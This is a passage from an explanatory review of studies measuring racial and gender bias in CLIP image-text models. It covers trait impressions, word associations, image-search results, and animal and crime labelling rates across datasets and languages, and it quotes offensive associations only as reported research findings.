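They also checked the method on 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. The nine OpenAI models' pleasantness scores had correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with human ratings, so the method captures at least part of how people judge pleasantness.

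### The effect of more training data

Wolfe and colleagues studied the effect of training data using 27 of the LAION models, which combine three designs, three dataset sizes and three lengths of training. Each figure below is the average correlation with human ratings for nine models.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
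| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.88 means that CLIP and the raters rank two random faces in the same order about 85% of the time. A correlation of 0.42 gives 64% and 0.36 gives 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. So even the models with the most data often differ from people on which of two faces looks smarter or more trustworthy.

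Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models form human-like impressions of things a photograph can't show, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, only when trained on the largest dataset. The results for "trustworthy" fit this well, but "smart", which a photograph can't show either, had reached its highest average correlation by 400 million pairs. The correlation for "gay" rose steadily with more data, from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.49. The amount of data needed seems to depend on the trait, and for "alert" more data moved the models further from the human raters.

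The models behind each average also differed widely. Among those trained on 2 billion pairs, the standard deviation was 0.18 for "trustworthy" and 0.15 for "smart", and the best model reached 0.59 and 0.62. The set of 80 million pairs is a sample from the set of 2 billion, but the set of 400 million is a separate collection and may differ in content as well as size. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the smallest and largest sets, where the increases for both "smart" and "trustworthy" were large and statistically significant.

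Training for longer on the same data made no clear difference to how closely the models' impressions matched people's, which suggests that variety in the data matters more than repetition. Even the shortest runs used 3 billion examples, so a model with only 80 million pairs was trained on each pair about 38 times.

The size of the model made no detectable difference either. Size may well matter little, but the test couldn't have detected an effect if there was one. Wolfe and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effects of several factors at once. Dividing their coefficients by the t-values gives standard errors of about 3.7 for the size of the image encoder and 5.5 for the size of the text encoder, on scales that run only from 0 to 1. To reach significance, an effect would have had to be larger than any possible change in a correlation. The standard errors are probably this large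 because models with larger image encoders also have larger text encoders, so the regression can't separate the two.

### Why some impressions are easier to learn

The best predictor of how well the models learned an impression was how much the raters agreed with each other about it. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between the raters' agreement and CLIP's similarity to the raters was 0.73 for OpenAI's models, 0.76 for the models with extra training on faces and 0.72 for the LAION models. The different families also learned mostly the same attributes well. Wolfe and colleagues argue that CLIP learns an impression to the extent that the society whose captions it learned from shares it. This makes sense because associations that many caption writers share will repeat across the data, while personal ones will mostly cancel out.

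Part of the relationship comes from measurement error. When raters disagree, the average of 30 ratings is less precise, so no model can predict it very well. But this can't explain why CLIP does so much worse on "smart" than on "happy". Peterson and colleagues trained a model directly on the ratings, and it explained more than half of the variation (a correlation above 0.7) in almost every attribute, including "smart" and "trustworthy". The raters therefore share a good deal of opinion that CLIP hasn't learned.

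When CLIP agrees with people about trustworthiness, it may be responding largely to smiles. Todorov and colleagues describe how altering faces by computer to seem more trustworthy also makes them look happier, even if the original ratings were of neutral faces. In the ViT-L/14 model that Wolfe and colleagues examined more closely, "trustworthy" scores correlated with "happy" and "smart" scores. They don't report how much CLIP and people agree on "trustworthy" among faces that look equally happy, so we can't tell whether CLIP has learned which facial features people trust or mainly that they trust smiling faces.

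CLIP links "trustworthy" with "smart", whereas these raters' judgements of the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). CLIP may be closer to people in general on this point. Peterson and colleagues note that earlier studies found a strong positive correlation between the two, and suggest that the children's faces in their set account for some of the discrepancies with earlier work. The overall pattern of correlations among the 34 attributes became more like the human one as the training data grew, with most of the change between 80 and 400 million pairs.

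### Comparing faces in pairs

A newer study suggests a weaker match between CLIP's similarities and people's impressions. Roygaga and Bharati (2026), in *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics*, tested six models on One Million Impressions, the Chicago Face Database (real portraits that psychologists often use) and a third set, UAF. For each pair of faces, they checked whether the one people had rated higher was also more similar to a sentence such as "a photo of a trustworthy face". Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

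They then replaced the plain sentence with five captions written by a multimodal language model, a chatbot-like system that accepts images. The captions describe how the trait appears in each face. The table shows agreement on trustworthiness, first using the plain sentence and then using captions from one such model, InternVL2.

| Model | Chicago Face Database | One Million Impressions | UAF |
|---|---|---|---|
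| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49% → 65% | 50% → 72% | 51% → 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48% → 63% | 43% → 74% | 44% → 69% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/32 | 45% → 67% | 57% → 77% | 53% → 72% |
| FaRL (extra training on faces) | 42% → 70% | 56% → 73% | 53% → 72% |
| MERU | 49% → 69% | 33% → 72% | 41% → 73% |
| HyCoCLIP | 51% → 71% | 58% → 79% | 55% → 72% |

Roygaga and Bharati write that similarity scores align with human ratings of traits like trustworthiness and attractiveness. Their results with the plain sentence don't support this for trustworthiness, where agreement was below 50% in 10 of the 18 tests. Agreement was higher for attractiveness, at 51% to 70%, and for happiness on the generated faces, at 68% to 76%. The happiness results are still below the roughly 85% implied by Wolfe and colleagues' best average.

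The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Roygaga and Bharati did not subtract a face's closeness to the opposite trait, so their results also reflect how close the face is to trait words in general. OpenAI's two models were also trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and Wolfe and colleagues found almost no agreement on trustworthiness in LAION models trained on about that many.

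Generated captions improve the results a lot, but it's doubtful how much of the improvement is due to CLIP. InternVL2 processes the face before CLIP compares it with the caption. If the caption mentions a warm smile, the result depends on what InternVL2 detected and how it associates smiles with trust. The higher figures therefore measure the two systems together.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found similar impressions in a chatbot. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports 13 experiments on four models, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably judged competence and trustworthiness from facial features and extended these judgements to related traits. Other researchers treat human-like impressions as a goal. *Knowing You at First Glance* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses vision-language models to predict the personality people will see in a face,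 for use in robots that interact with humans.

### Agreement with people and gaps between races

A correlation with human ratings doesn't measure a difference between races. If raters found Black and White faces equally smart on average and CLIP ranked every face exactly as they did, the correlation would be 1 and there would be no racial gap in the rankings. If the raters favoured White faces instead, CLIP would too, and the correlation would still be 1. CLIP could also have a gap that the raters don't. Few of the 1,004 faces are Black, so a model could lower the "smart" score of every Black face and still put most pairs of faces in the same order.

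Roygaga and Bharati report demographic disparities that mirror known human biases. But their agreement percentages combine all the faces in each set, so they don't show the direction or size of any difference between groups.

Wolfe and colleagues also tested how well CLIP matches people's ratings of race and skin colour. In the models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, the average correlation was 0.82 for both "Asian" and "Hispanic", but only 0.41 for "Black", 0.36 for skin colour and 0.00 for "White". The last three are lower than expected given how much the raters agreed with each other.

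The shortage of Black faces may be part of the reason. When only a few faces in a ranking are Black, the correlation for "Black" depends mostly on how the model orders the others. Peterson and colleagues' model also predicted "Black" less well than the raters' agreement would allow, and they thought the choice of faces was the more likely cause. For "White", a better explanation may be that captions rarely say that someone is white, which would fit the evidence that CLIP treats white as the default.

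These weak correlations show only how well the models connect faces with particular words for race and colour. Race could still have a large influence on CLIP's other scores. A model could rank faces badly for "dark skin color" and still give darker-skinned people lower scores for "smart", because the "smart" score depends only on the image and the word "smart".

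## Which words for behaviour, ability and status does CLIP attach to which groups?

Comparing CLIP's scores for different groups is a more direct way to find out whether it favours one over another. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* by matching real photographs against 374 words for behaviour, ability, status and other characteristics. In the model they examined most closely, the education word most strongly linked to East Asian faces was "smart", while for White faces it was "dumb" and for Black faces it was "underrepresented". The crime word most strongly linked to Black faces was "felon", and for Middle Eastern faces it was "terrorist". Later work suggests that many such links vary between CLIP models.

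### The words and the models

Hamidieh and colleagues built their word list, So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), from lists in earlier research and suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5, of which they kept about 40%. Their summary mentions ten categories, but the published list has nine: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, healthcare, portrayal in the media, politics, religion and occupation. The tenth is probably "stereotyping", which appears only in the results, with words such as "redneck" and "geek". The results also include "migrant" and "welfare-dependent", which aren't in the published list, so the list doesn't exactly match what the team tested.

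Each word went into a short sentence, such as "a photo of an ambitious person" or "a photo of a nurse". The researchers then calculated the sentence's cosine similarity to every face in the training portion of FairFace. They did this with four models:

- OpenAI's ViT-B/32
- OpenCLIP, a larger ViT-H/14 model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs
- FaceCLIP, trained on LAION pictures of faces
- DebiasCLIP, which another team had altered to reduce gender bias

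The scores for single words below are all from OpenCLIP.

### The association score

To measure how strongly a word is linked to a group, Hamidieh and colleagues calculated

score = (average similarity for the group − average similarity for everyone else) / standard deviation over all faces

Suppose "a photo of a smart person" has an average similarity of 0.244 to East Asian faces and 0.240 to all other faces, with a standard deviation of 0.010 (the numbers are invented). The score is 0.004 / 0.010 = 0.4. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random East Asian face fits the phrase better than a random face from the other groups about 61% of the time.

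Unlike the difference score that Hausladen and colleagues used, this score still includes how close a group's faces are to text in general. OpenCLIP's results may reflect this. Its top words for East Asian faces average 0.58 across the ten categories, compared with 0.27 for Black faces. The highest-scoring political word for Black faces, "populist", scores −0.07, so every political word the team tested fits Black faces less well than everyone else's.

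### "Smart", "dumb" and "felon"

The table shows the word with the highest score for each group in five of the ten categories.

| Faces | Behaviour | Education and employment | Crime | Media portrayal | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | content (0.46) | dumb (0.33) | psychopath (0.32) | sassy (0.52) | attorney (0.87) |
| Black | welfare-dependent (0.20) | underrepresented (0.39) | felon (0.37) | ghetto (0.42) | porter (0.48) |
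| Latino | naggy (0.16) | undocumented (0.64) | gang-related (0.20) | immigrant (0.28) | counselor (0.25) |
| Middle Eastern | ashamed (0.34) | migrant (0.28) | terrorist (1.05) | barbaric (0.32) | historian (0.44) |
| East Asian | conformist (0.84) | smart (0.44) | abnormal (0.40) | oriental (1.14) | pianist (0.50) |

"Dumb" is the top education word for White faces and for no other group in the table. If CLIP tied low intelligence mainly to darker skin, one would expect it to be the top word for Black faces. However, a group's top word is only the one CLIP links to it most strongly within a category, and another group could have a stronger link to the same word. Black faces could score as high as 0.39 for "dumb", above the White score of 0.33, and "underrepresented" would still be their top word.

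The table implies that CLIP associates "smart" more strongly with East Asian faces than with White, Black or Middle Eastern ones, because no education word scores above 0.39 for those three groups. Since "smart" and "dumb" are in the same category, East Asian faces must also score higher for "smart" than for "dumb", and White faces must score higher for "dumb" than for "smart". This contrast is more informative than either score alone, because it is unlikely to result from one group's faces scoring higher with text in general.

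"Intelligent" is on the behaviour list, but Hamidieh and colleagues don't report a score for it. If they tested it in that category, its score is at most 0.20 for Black faces, 0.16 for Latino faces and 0.46 for White faces. The true scores could be in any order.

CLIP can also link a word to a group without treating it as a description of that group. The top "stereotyping" word for Black faces is "racist", with a score of 0.40. The most likely reason is that photographs of Black people often appear with texts about racism, such as news reports. "Underrepresented" may have a similar origin. Such links can still be offensive, because a search for "a racist person" could return mostly Black faces.

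The crime category needs particular care because every word on its published list is negative, and one of them has to rank first for each group. Even a model with tiny differences between groups would produce a list of insults. For Indian faces, which are not in the table, the top word was "fraud". The size of the scores is therefore more informative than the words. "Felon" for Black faces and "psychopath" for White faces have similar scores, and neither is large. The score for "terrorist" is much larger, at 1.05. It means that a random Middle Eastern face fits the word better than a random other face more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's model also linked "terrorist" to Middle Eastern men, so this result doesn't depend on OpenCLIP alone.

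### "Ambitious" men and "bossy" women

When there are only two groups, one group's score is the negative of the other's. "Ambitious" was the top behaviour word for men, at 0.53, so it scored −0.53 for women. The top behaviour word for women was "bossy", at 0.60. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that CLIP associates positive behaviours with men and negative behaviours with women.

That conclusion is broad for one word per gender, and other categories don't fit it. The top crime word for men was "terrorist" (0.75), and the top word for their portrayal in the media was "barbaric" (0.43). The highest crime-word score for women was 0.02, so practically all the crime words either leaned towards men or were neutral. The results for wealth and status are clearer. The top education and employment word was "rich" for men (0.62) and "underrepresented" for women (0.21).

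OpenAI's model also matched "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with men than with women in every racial group. It matched both words more strongly with East Asian faces than with White ones. Some of the largest gender differences in OpenCLIP are weak evidence of stereotypes, because they involve words that already imply a gender, such as "handsome" (1.19 for men) and "princess" (1.09 for women).

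### The hundred best matches

The second test resembles an image search. For each word, Hamidieh and colleagues retrieved the 100 faces with the highest similarity and counted how many belonged to each group. They summarised the counts by normalised entropy. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of n groups, this is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

with a group that has no faces adding nothing to the sum. The result is 1 if all groups have equal shares and 0 if one group fills every place. With 50 men and 50 women H is 1, and with 80 men and 20 women it is 0.72. It is also 0.72 with 80 women and 20 men, so the figure measures how uneven the results are but not whom they favour. It can also look reassuring when there are many groups. If 40 of the 100 faces came from one race and 10 from each of the other six, H would still be 0.90.

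Averaged over the words in each category, the results were most uneven by gender for occupations and most uneven by race for religion, politics and education. On this measure, OpenCLIP, which produced the racial links in the table above, had the most even results by race of the four models and the least even by gender.

More than half of the 100 faces OpenCLIP retrieved for "homemaker" were Indian women, who would make up about 7 if the race-gender groups were equally represented. "CEO" retrieved mainly White men and "farmer" mainly Indian men. Almost all the behaviour words retrieved few Black or Latino faces. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a system which rarely connects people with words for human behaviour could dehumanise them. Part of the cause may be that OpenCLIP places these faces further from text of any kind.

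Looking only at the best matches greatly magnifies small differences. Suppose two groups of 50,000 faces have similarity scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A random face from the higher group scores above one from the lower group only about 64% of the time, but the higher group fills about 85 of the top 100 places. The top 100 is the right thing to measure for someone using an image search, but a page full of one group doesn't show that CLIP separates the groups sharply.

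### The same test on other models

In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) ran the top-100 test for 33 healthcare jobs on two OpenAI models and two OpenCLIP models. Some links were stable, such as "nurse", for which at least 90 of the 100 faces were women in every model. For "dermatologist", however, men made up 78% of the faces in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 but 24% in its ViT-B/32, and 81% in one OpenCLIP model but 13% in the other. The most common race also varied between models. Indian faces came first for 28 of the 33 jobs in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 but for only 9 in its ViT-H/14, where Latino faces led for 12 and Black faces for 7.

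This matters for the So-B-IT results because OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which was trained on the same LAION collection, also produced Hamidieh and colleagues' scores for single words. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that an audit of one model can't replace an audit of another, and their figures support this.

They also present their results as confirming earlier findings that such models link high-status jobs with White men, but their averages don't show this for race. Indian faces had the largest share for 13 of the 14 types of physician, and White faces only for psychiatrists. For "surgeon", 33% of the faces were Indian and 13% White. Black faces had less than an equal one-seventh share for all 14 types, but made up 39% of midwives and 23% of ward attendants. Black faces were also rare among paramedics (5%) and ambulance drivers (6%), so their share didn't simply follow job status.

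Siddiqui and colleagues cite a short paper by Baherwani and Vincent, *Racial and gender stereotypes encoded into CLIP* (2024), as showing that race and gender strongly influence how CLIP interprets demeanour and intelligence in FairFace photographs. They don't give the direction or size of the effect.

### What else differs between the photographs?

The pictures in FairFace are everyday photographs, mostly from Flickr, and they differ in expression, lighting, clothing and background. If the Indian women in FairFace more often wear traditional dress or stand in a kitchen, CLIP could match them with "homemaker" partly for that reason. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because each picture contains only a face, any link between a picture and a word must come from the model's own bias. Their audit also doesn't control for smiling, whereas Hausladen and colleagues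 did so with generated faces.

Hamidieh and colleagues point out that the annotators' race labels may already contain stereotypes. If annotators used a beard or a headscarf to decide that someone was Middle Eastern, the group labelled Middle Eastern would include more people with beards or headscarves, and CLIP's response to those features would look like a response to race.

The choice of words also affects the results. Only about 5 of the 23 published words for education and wealth are flattering, and Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their choices lean towards Western concerns. One alternative is to use pairs of opposites from social psychology. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) had CLIP models choose between sentences about a "trustworthy" and an "untrustworthy" person, and between "powerful" and "powerless", so the models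 always had an option that wasn't an insult.

The audit also didn't have people rate the FairFace photographs for words such as "smart" or "bossy", so the results can't show whether CLIP links these words to groups more or less strongly than the people who wrote its captions do. The results do show differences between groups, which can be measured without human ratings.

### Doctors and physician assistants

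*Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (Lui, Chia and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on generated images of car mechanics, chefs, pilots, doctors and firefighters. The researchers made the images with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. To keep the rest of each picture constant, they used a second program to mark the outline of the person, then had Stable Diffusion repaint that area four times, with a Black, a White, an East Asian and an Indian worker. They kept only sets in which a race classifier recognised all four versions as intended. The final collection had 1,200 sets for each job, or 24,000 images in total.

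They then tested three ViT-B/32 CLIP models on choosing the right job from a list. One was OpenAI's original, and the others were trained on LAION collections of 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. For each set of four versions, they calculated the standard deviation of the probability each model gave the right job. With an easy list that included "doctor", "nurse", "pilot" and "driver", the median standard deviation was below 0.02 in all three models, so race made little difference.

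With a harder list for each job, the median rose to between 0.12 and 0.17. The list for doctors included "physician assistant". A photograph may not be enough to tell the two jobs apart, but this should affect every race equally. The models correctly identified Black doctors 10 to 24 percentage points less often than White doctors, and labelled them as physician assistants 34% more often.

Other jobs showed a similar pattern. Two of the models labelled Black chefs as line cooks about twice as often as they did White chefs, and most of the models tended to label pilots from the other three groups as flight stewards. But the model trained on 400 million LAION pairs correctly identified Indian and East Asian doctors more often than White ones, by 12 points.

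Lui and colleagues write that only race changes within a set, but the repainted area covers the whole person, including clothes and expression. If the generator tends to give Black doctors a less visible stethoscope, CLIP could respond to that rather than to race. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to process its prompts, so the pictures aren't independent of the kind of model they are meant to test.

Crowdworkers reviewed 4,000 of the images and found no significant difference in quality between the races. They saw the intended race in 91% of the images. For each group other than White, the researchers looked at ten sets in which CLIP had recognised the White worker's job but not the other worker's, and in most of these the two pictures looked alike. Repainting sometimes changed the apparent gender, so the researchers made a smaller collection with the gender specified. The models ranked in the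 same order of fairness on this collection, although this doesn't test the gap for Black doctors. The checks make poor image quality an unlikely explanation for that gap, but a small, consistent difference in clothing or expression could still account for part of it.

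## How often does CLIP label people as criminals or animals?

In OpenAI's own test of CLIP in 2021, 14.4% of Black faces got an animal label, nearly twice the next-highest rate for any race. Labels such as "thief" and "criminal" went most often to White and Indian faces. When other researchers ran similar tests on other CLIP models, animal labels almost disappeared. Crime labels remained common, but the groups that got them most often varied by model.

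### Why animal labels are a separate problem

Animal names can insult anyone, but for Black people they also recall a long history of racist comparisons with apes. Soon after first meeting West Africans, Europeans began to describe them as closer to apes than to other humans, according to *Dehumanization and Perceptions of Immoral Intergroup Behavior*. In 2018 the clothing company H&M withdrew an advertisement showing a Black boy in a sweatshirt with the words "coolest monkey in the jungle".

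Open depictions of this kind have become rare in the United States, but the association persists. Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues found in *Not Yet Human* (2008) that participants in laboratory studies implicitly linked Black people with apes. This association affected what participants perceived and made them more willing to endorse violence against Black suspects. The researchers also found more ape-related words in news articles about Black people convicted of capital crimes than in those about White convicts.

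Even if CLIP called 5% of every race "gorilla", the label would therefore do more damage to Black people.

### How Google removed the gorillas

Google released its Photos app, which automatically sorts and labels users' pictures, in May 2015. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that the Google executive Yonatan Zunger replied to Alciné, "This is 100% not OK".

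Google's lasting fix was to stop using the label "gorilla". For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), Wired loaded 40,000 images into the app and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four terms. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. For *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), The New York Times ran a similar test with 44 images, and the app found no baboons or orangutans either. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates.

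A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and later left the company, supported removing the gorilla label, at least for a while, because people rarely need it. Two former employees said the original error happened because Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. The newspaper also reported that a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that the company fixed the fault before release.

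Blocking one word doesn't prevent other bad labels. In 2020, Google's image-labelling service tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

Even this limited remedy is harder to apply to CLIP. Google controlled the list of labels in its Photos app, but anyone who downloads CLIP can type in "gorilla" as a label. OpenAI can't block the word in copies that other people run, though a company can block it in its own product.

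### OpenAI's test of 10,000 faces

OpenAI published its test in the paper that introduced CLIP, and Agarwal and colleagues discuss it in their follow-up. The model was ViT-L/14. It had to match each of 10,000 FairFace photographs to one of 21 labels:

- 14 labels that combined FairFace's seven races with its two genders
- "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"
- "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"

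The table shows how many faces in each group got a label of each harmful kind.

| Faces | Non-human | Crime-related | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

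Black faces had by far the highest rate of non-human labels, but three other groups had higher rates of crime labels. Each face got only one label, so the two rates can be added. The totals for Black, Indian and White faces are almost the same, so a test with a single category of "harmful labels" would not have shown how these groups differed.

The result on animal labels is unlikely to be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues give a confidence interval of 12.6% to 16.4% for the rate among Black faces, well above the rate among Indian faces. Across all races, 4.9% of faces got a non-human label.

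To be chosen, a crime word also had to score higher than the label naming the person's race and gender, so the high rate of crime labels for White faces doesn't show that CLIP links White people with crime more strongly than Black people. Suppose photographs of a White man and a Black man both have a similarity of 0.24 to "criminal" (the numbers are invented). If the first has a similarity of 0.23 to "white man" and the second has 0.25 to "black man", CLIP will label only the White man a criminal.

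White faces probably had weaker correct labels to compete with the crime words. Hausladen and colleagues found that naming the race improves the match for nearly all Black faces but for only about half of White ones. In a separate part of OpenAI's tests, CLIP got the race right for 58% of White faces and 91% of the others. Weaker labels for White faces don't explain why Indian faces were given crime labels at almost the same rate.

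CLIP matched about one Black face in seven more closely to an animal word than to a label naming Black people. This is more troubling because labels that name Black people usually fit Black faces well.

CLIP also gave crime labels to a larger share of men (16.5%) than women (9.8%). These labels were most common for people under 20, at about 18%, compared with about 12% for people aged 20 to 60 and 0% for people over 70. People under 20 also had the highest rate of non-human labels, at 14%.

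### Adding the word "child"

Because the rates were high for young people, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and photographs but added the label "child". The table shows the share of each age group that got any harmful label, whether non-human or crime-related.

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
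| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

CLIP assigned an animal or crime label to about a third of the children aged 3 to 9 when using the original list, which had no label that suited a young child. Most of these errors disappeared once a suitable label was added. The high rate was therefore largely due to the missing label rather than a strong link between children and crime or animals.

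This makes any single rate hard to interpret. "CLIP labels 14.4% of Black people as animals" is true only of one model, one set of photographs and one list of labels. Adding "child" hardly changed the rates for adults, but a different word might have. Agarwal and colleagues didn't publish the rates by race for the longer list, so readers can't tell how many of the Black faces with animal labels belonged to children, or how large the gap between races was with "child" available.

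Comparing groups on the same list of labels is safer than quoting one rate, but it can still mislead. The list may contain a better-fitting alternative for one group than for another, as the crime labels for White faces show.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) uses much shorter lists, with only two labels at a time, such as "gorilla" and "person", or "criminal" and "innocent person". These pairs give CLIP a harmless label that suits a human face, and no race labels interfere. Some of the other pairs are less balanced. With "drug dealer" and "pedestrian", the harmless label suggests a street, so a close-up portrait might fit "drug dealer" better no matter whom it shows.

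### Animal labels nearly vanish, crime labels don't

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) repeats OpenAI's test on a smaller OpenAI model, ViT-B/16, using the same kinds of labels, each in the phrase "a photo of a …". Only 0.2% of Black faces got a non-human label, and no group had a higher rate. It is unclear whether OpenAI had put its labels into a phrase. With the bare labels, the model classified all the images much less accurately.

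A year later, *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of choosing training data for CLIP models, reported results for its two best models. One was trained on image-text pairs selected from the project's own pool, in which the team had blurred people's faces. The other was also trained on four outside collections, in which the team had not blurred faces. The team tested animal and crime labels separately, each time alongside the 14 race-gender labels. In FairFace, no group's faces received animal labels more than 0.1% of the time. The paper gives 0.1% as the overall maximum, but its UTKFace results include a rate of 0.2% for White faces.

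Crime labels remained common, as the FairFace results show.

| Model | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 16.4% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 3.0% | 26.9% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DataComp, own pool | 4.4% | 24.3% | 8.8% | 14.3% | 23.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
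| DataComp, with outside data | 18.4% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 22.9% | 20.9% | 35.3% | 30.9% |

White faces had the highest rate of crime labels in three of the models and the lowest in the fourth. OpenAI's models gave almost no East Asian faces a crime label, but one of DataComp's models gave one to 30.9% of them. Black faces never had the highest rate, but because the race labels competed with the crime labels, this doesn't prove that the models don't associate Black people with crime. Hamidieh and colleagues used an association score without competing labels and found a link between Black faces and "felon" in another CLIP model.

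The rate of crime labels also depends on the set of photographs. The DataComp model with outside data gave crime labels to 35.3% of Southeast Asian and 30.9% of East Asian faces in FairFace, but to 13.2% of Asian faces in UTKFace.

The animal labels may have disappeared because of the training data or the exact wording of the labels. None of these tests reran OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with the original list, so they can't separate the two explanations. Model size can't fully explain the change, because DataComp's models have the same ViT-L/14 design as the one OpenAI tested. Testing crime and animal labels separately can't explain it either, because removing competing crime labels can only raise the number of animal labels or leave it unchanged. Blurred faces might have made a difference in one DataComp model, but the other was trained on many unblurred faces. Tests on the Chicago Face Database give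 more direct evidence about how training data affects crime labels.

The 14.4% figure is therefore best treated as a historical result for one model. It shows that a CLIP model can give Black people animal labels at a high rate, but the later tests show this isn't true of CLIP models in general.

### A red circle makes people look guilty

Changing the picture can have as much effect as changing the labels. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) mainly shows that drawing a red circle around part of an image is a useful way to make CLIP respond to that part. The researchers also tested whether the circle makes CLIP more likely to label people as criminals.

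The test used 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 pictures of people cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The list had neutral labels ("man", "woman", "person"), positive ones ("honest man" and so on) and OpenAI's three crime labels. The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP gave a crime label, before and after adding the circle.

| Model | Generated faces | People in COCO |
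|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, higher image resolution | 63.9% → 80.9% | 29.8% → 47.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.9% → 67.5% | 28.6% → 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2% → 62.9% | 23.9% → 56.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.8% → 29.5% | 22.9% → 46.9% |
| RN50x16 | 52.9% → 47.7% | 43.0% → 46.9% |

The circle raised the rate in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the comparison on generated faces with RN50x16, which has an older type of image encoder. In COCO, the circle also sharply reduced the positive labels, from 25.0% to 2.7% with ViT-L/14.

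The researchers suggest that CLIP's training data includes missing-person notices and police footage in which someone has circled a person. They searched 6 million images from CLIP's training data and confirmed 70 with markings drawn on them, or about 0.001%. One has a caption about a man carrying a gun. This makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers say they can't be certain of it.

Even without a circle, ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to 57.9% of the generated faces, while no group exceeded 25% in OpenAI's test of that design. The two tests used different images, and the list of labels for the generated faces left out the race labels that CLIP could choose instead of "criminal" or "thief" in OpenAI's test.

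The experiment didn't compare races, but it suggests that a racial gap could arise from the style of the pictures rather than from the faces. If a collection contains more police photographs of one group than of another, CLIP could give that group more crime labels.

### The same faces in ten languages

Most of these tests use English labels. Al Sahili and colleagues tested three multilingual versions of CLIP on about 11,000 FairFace photographs, balanced by race and gender, with labels in ten languages. A model's embedding of a photograph doesn't depend on the language of the label, so any difference between languages must come from the text.

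The largest differences were often between English and Xhosa, a South African language with few captions on the web.

| Model | Crime, English | Crime, Xhosa | Non-human, English | Non-human, Xhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CLIP | 22.0% | 34.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| NLLB-CLIP | 12.8% | 40.5% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | 3.9% | 26.8% | 0.05% | 4.4% |

(The caption to these figures in the paper describes the crime column as the share of faces assigned to a "protected class". But the paper's method section defines the rates as shares of harmful labels, which fits the numbers better.)

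With English labels, all three models gave fewer than 1 face in 200 a non-human label, in line with the results from 2022 and 2023. With Xhosa labels, the rates were at least nine times as high. Other languages show no simple pattern. For example, with Slovenian labels, M-CLIP gave 48.9% of the faces a crime label and NLLB-CLIP gave 0.6%.

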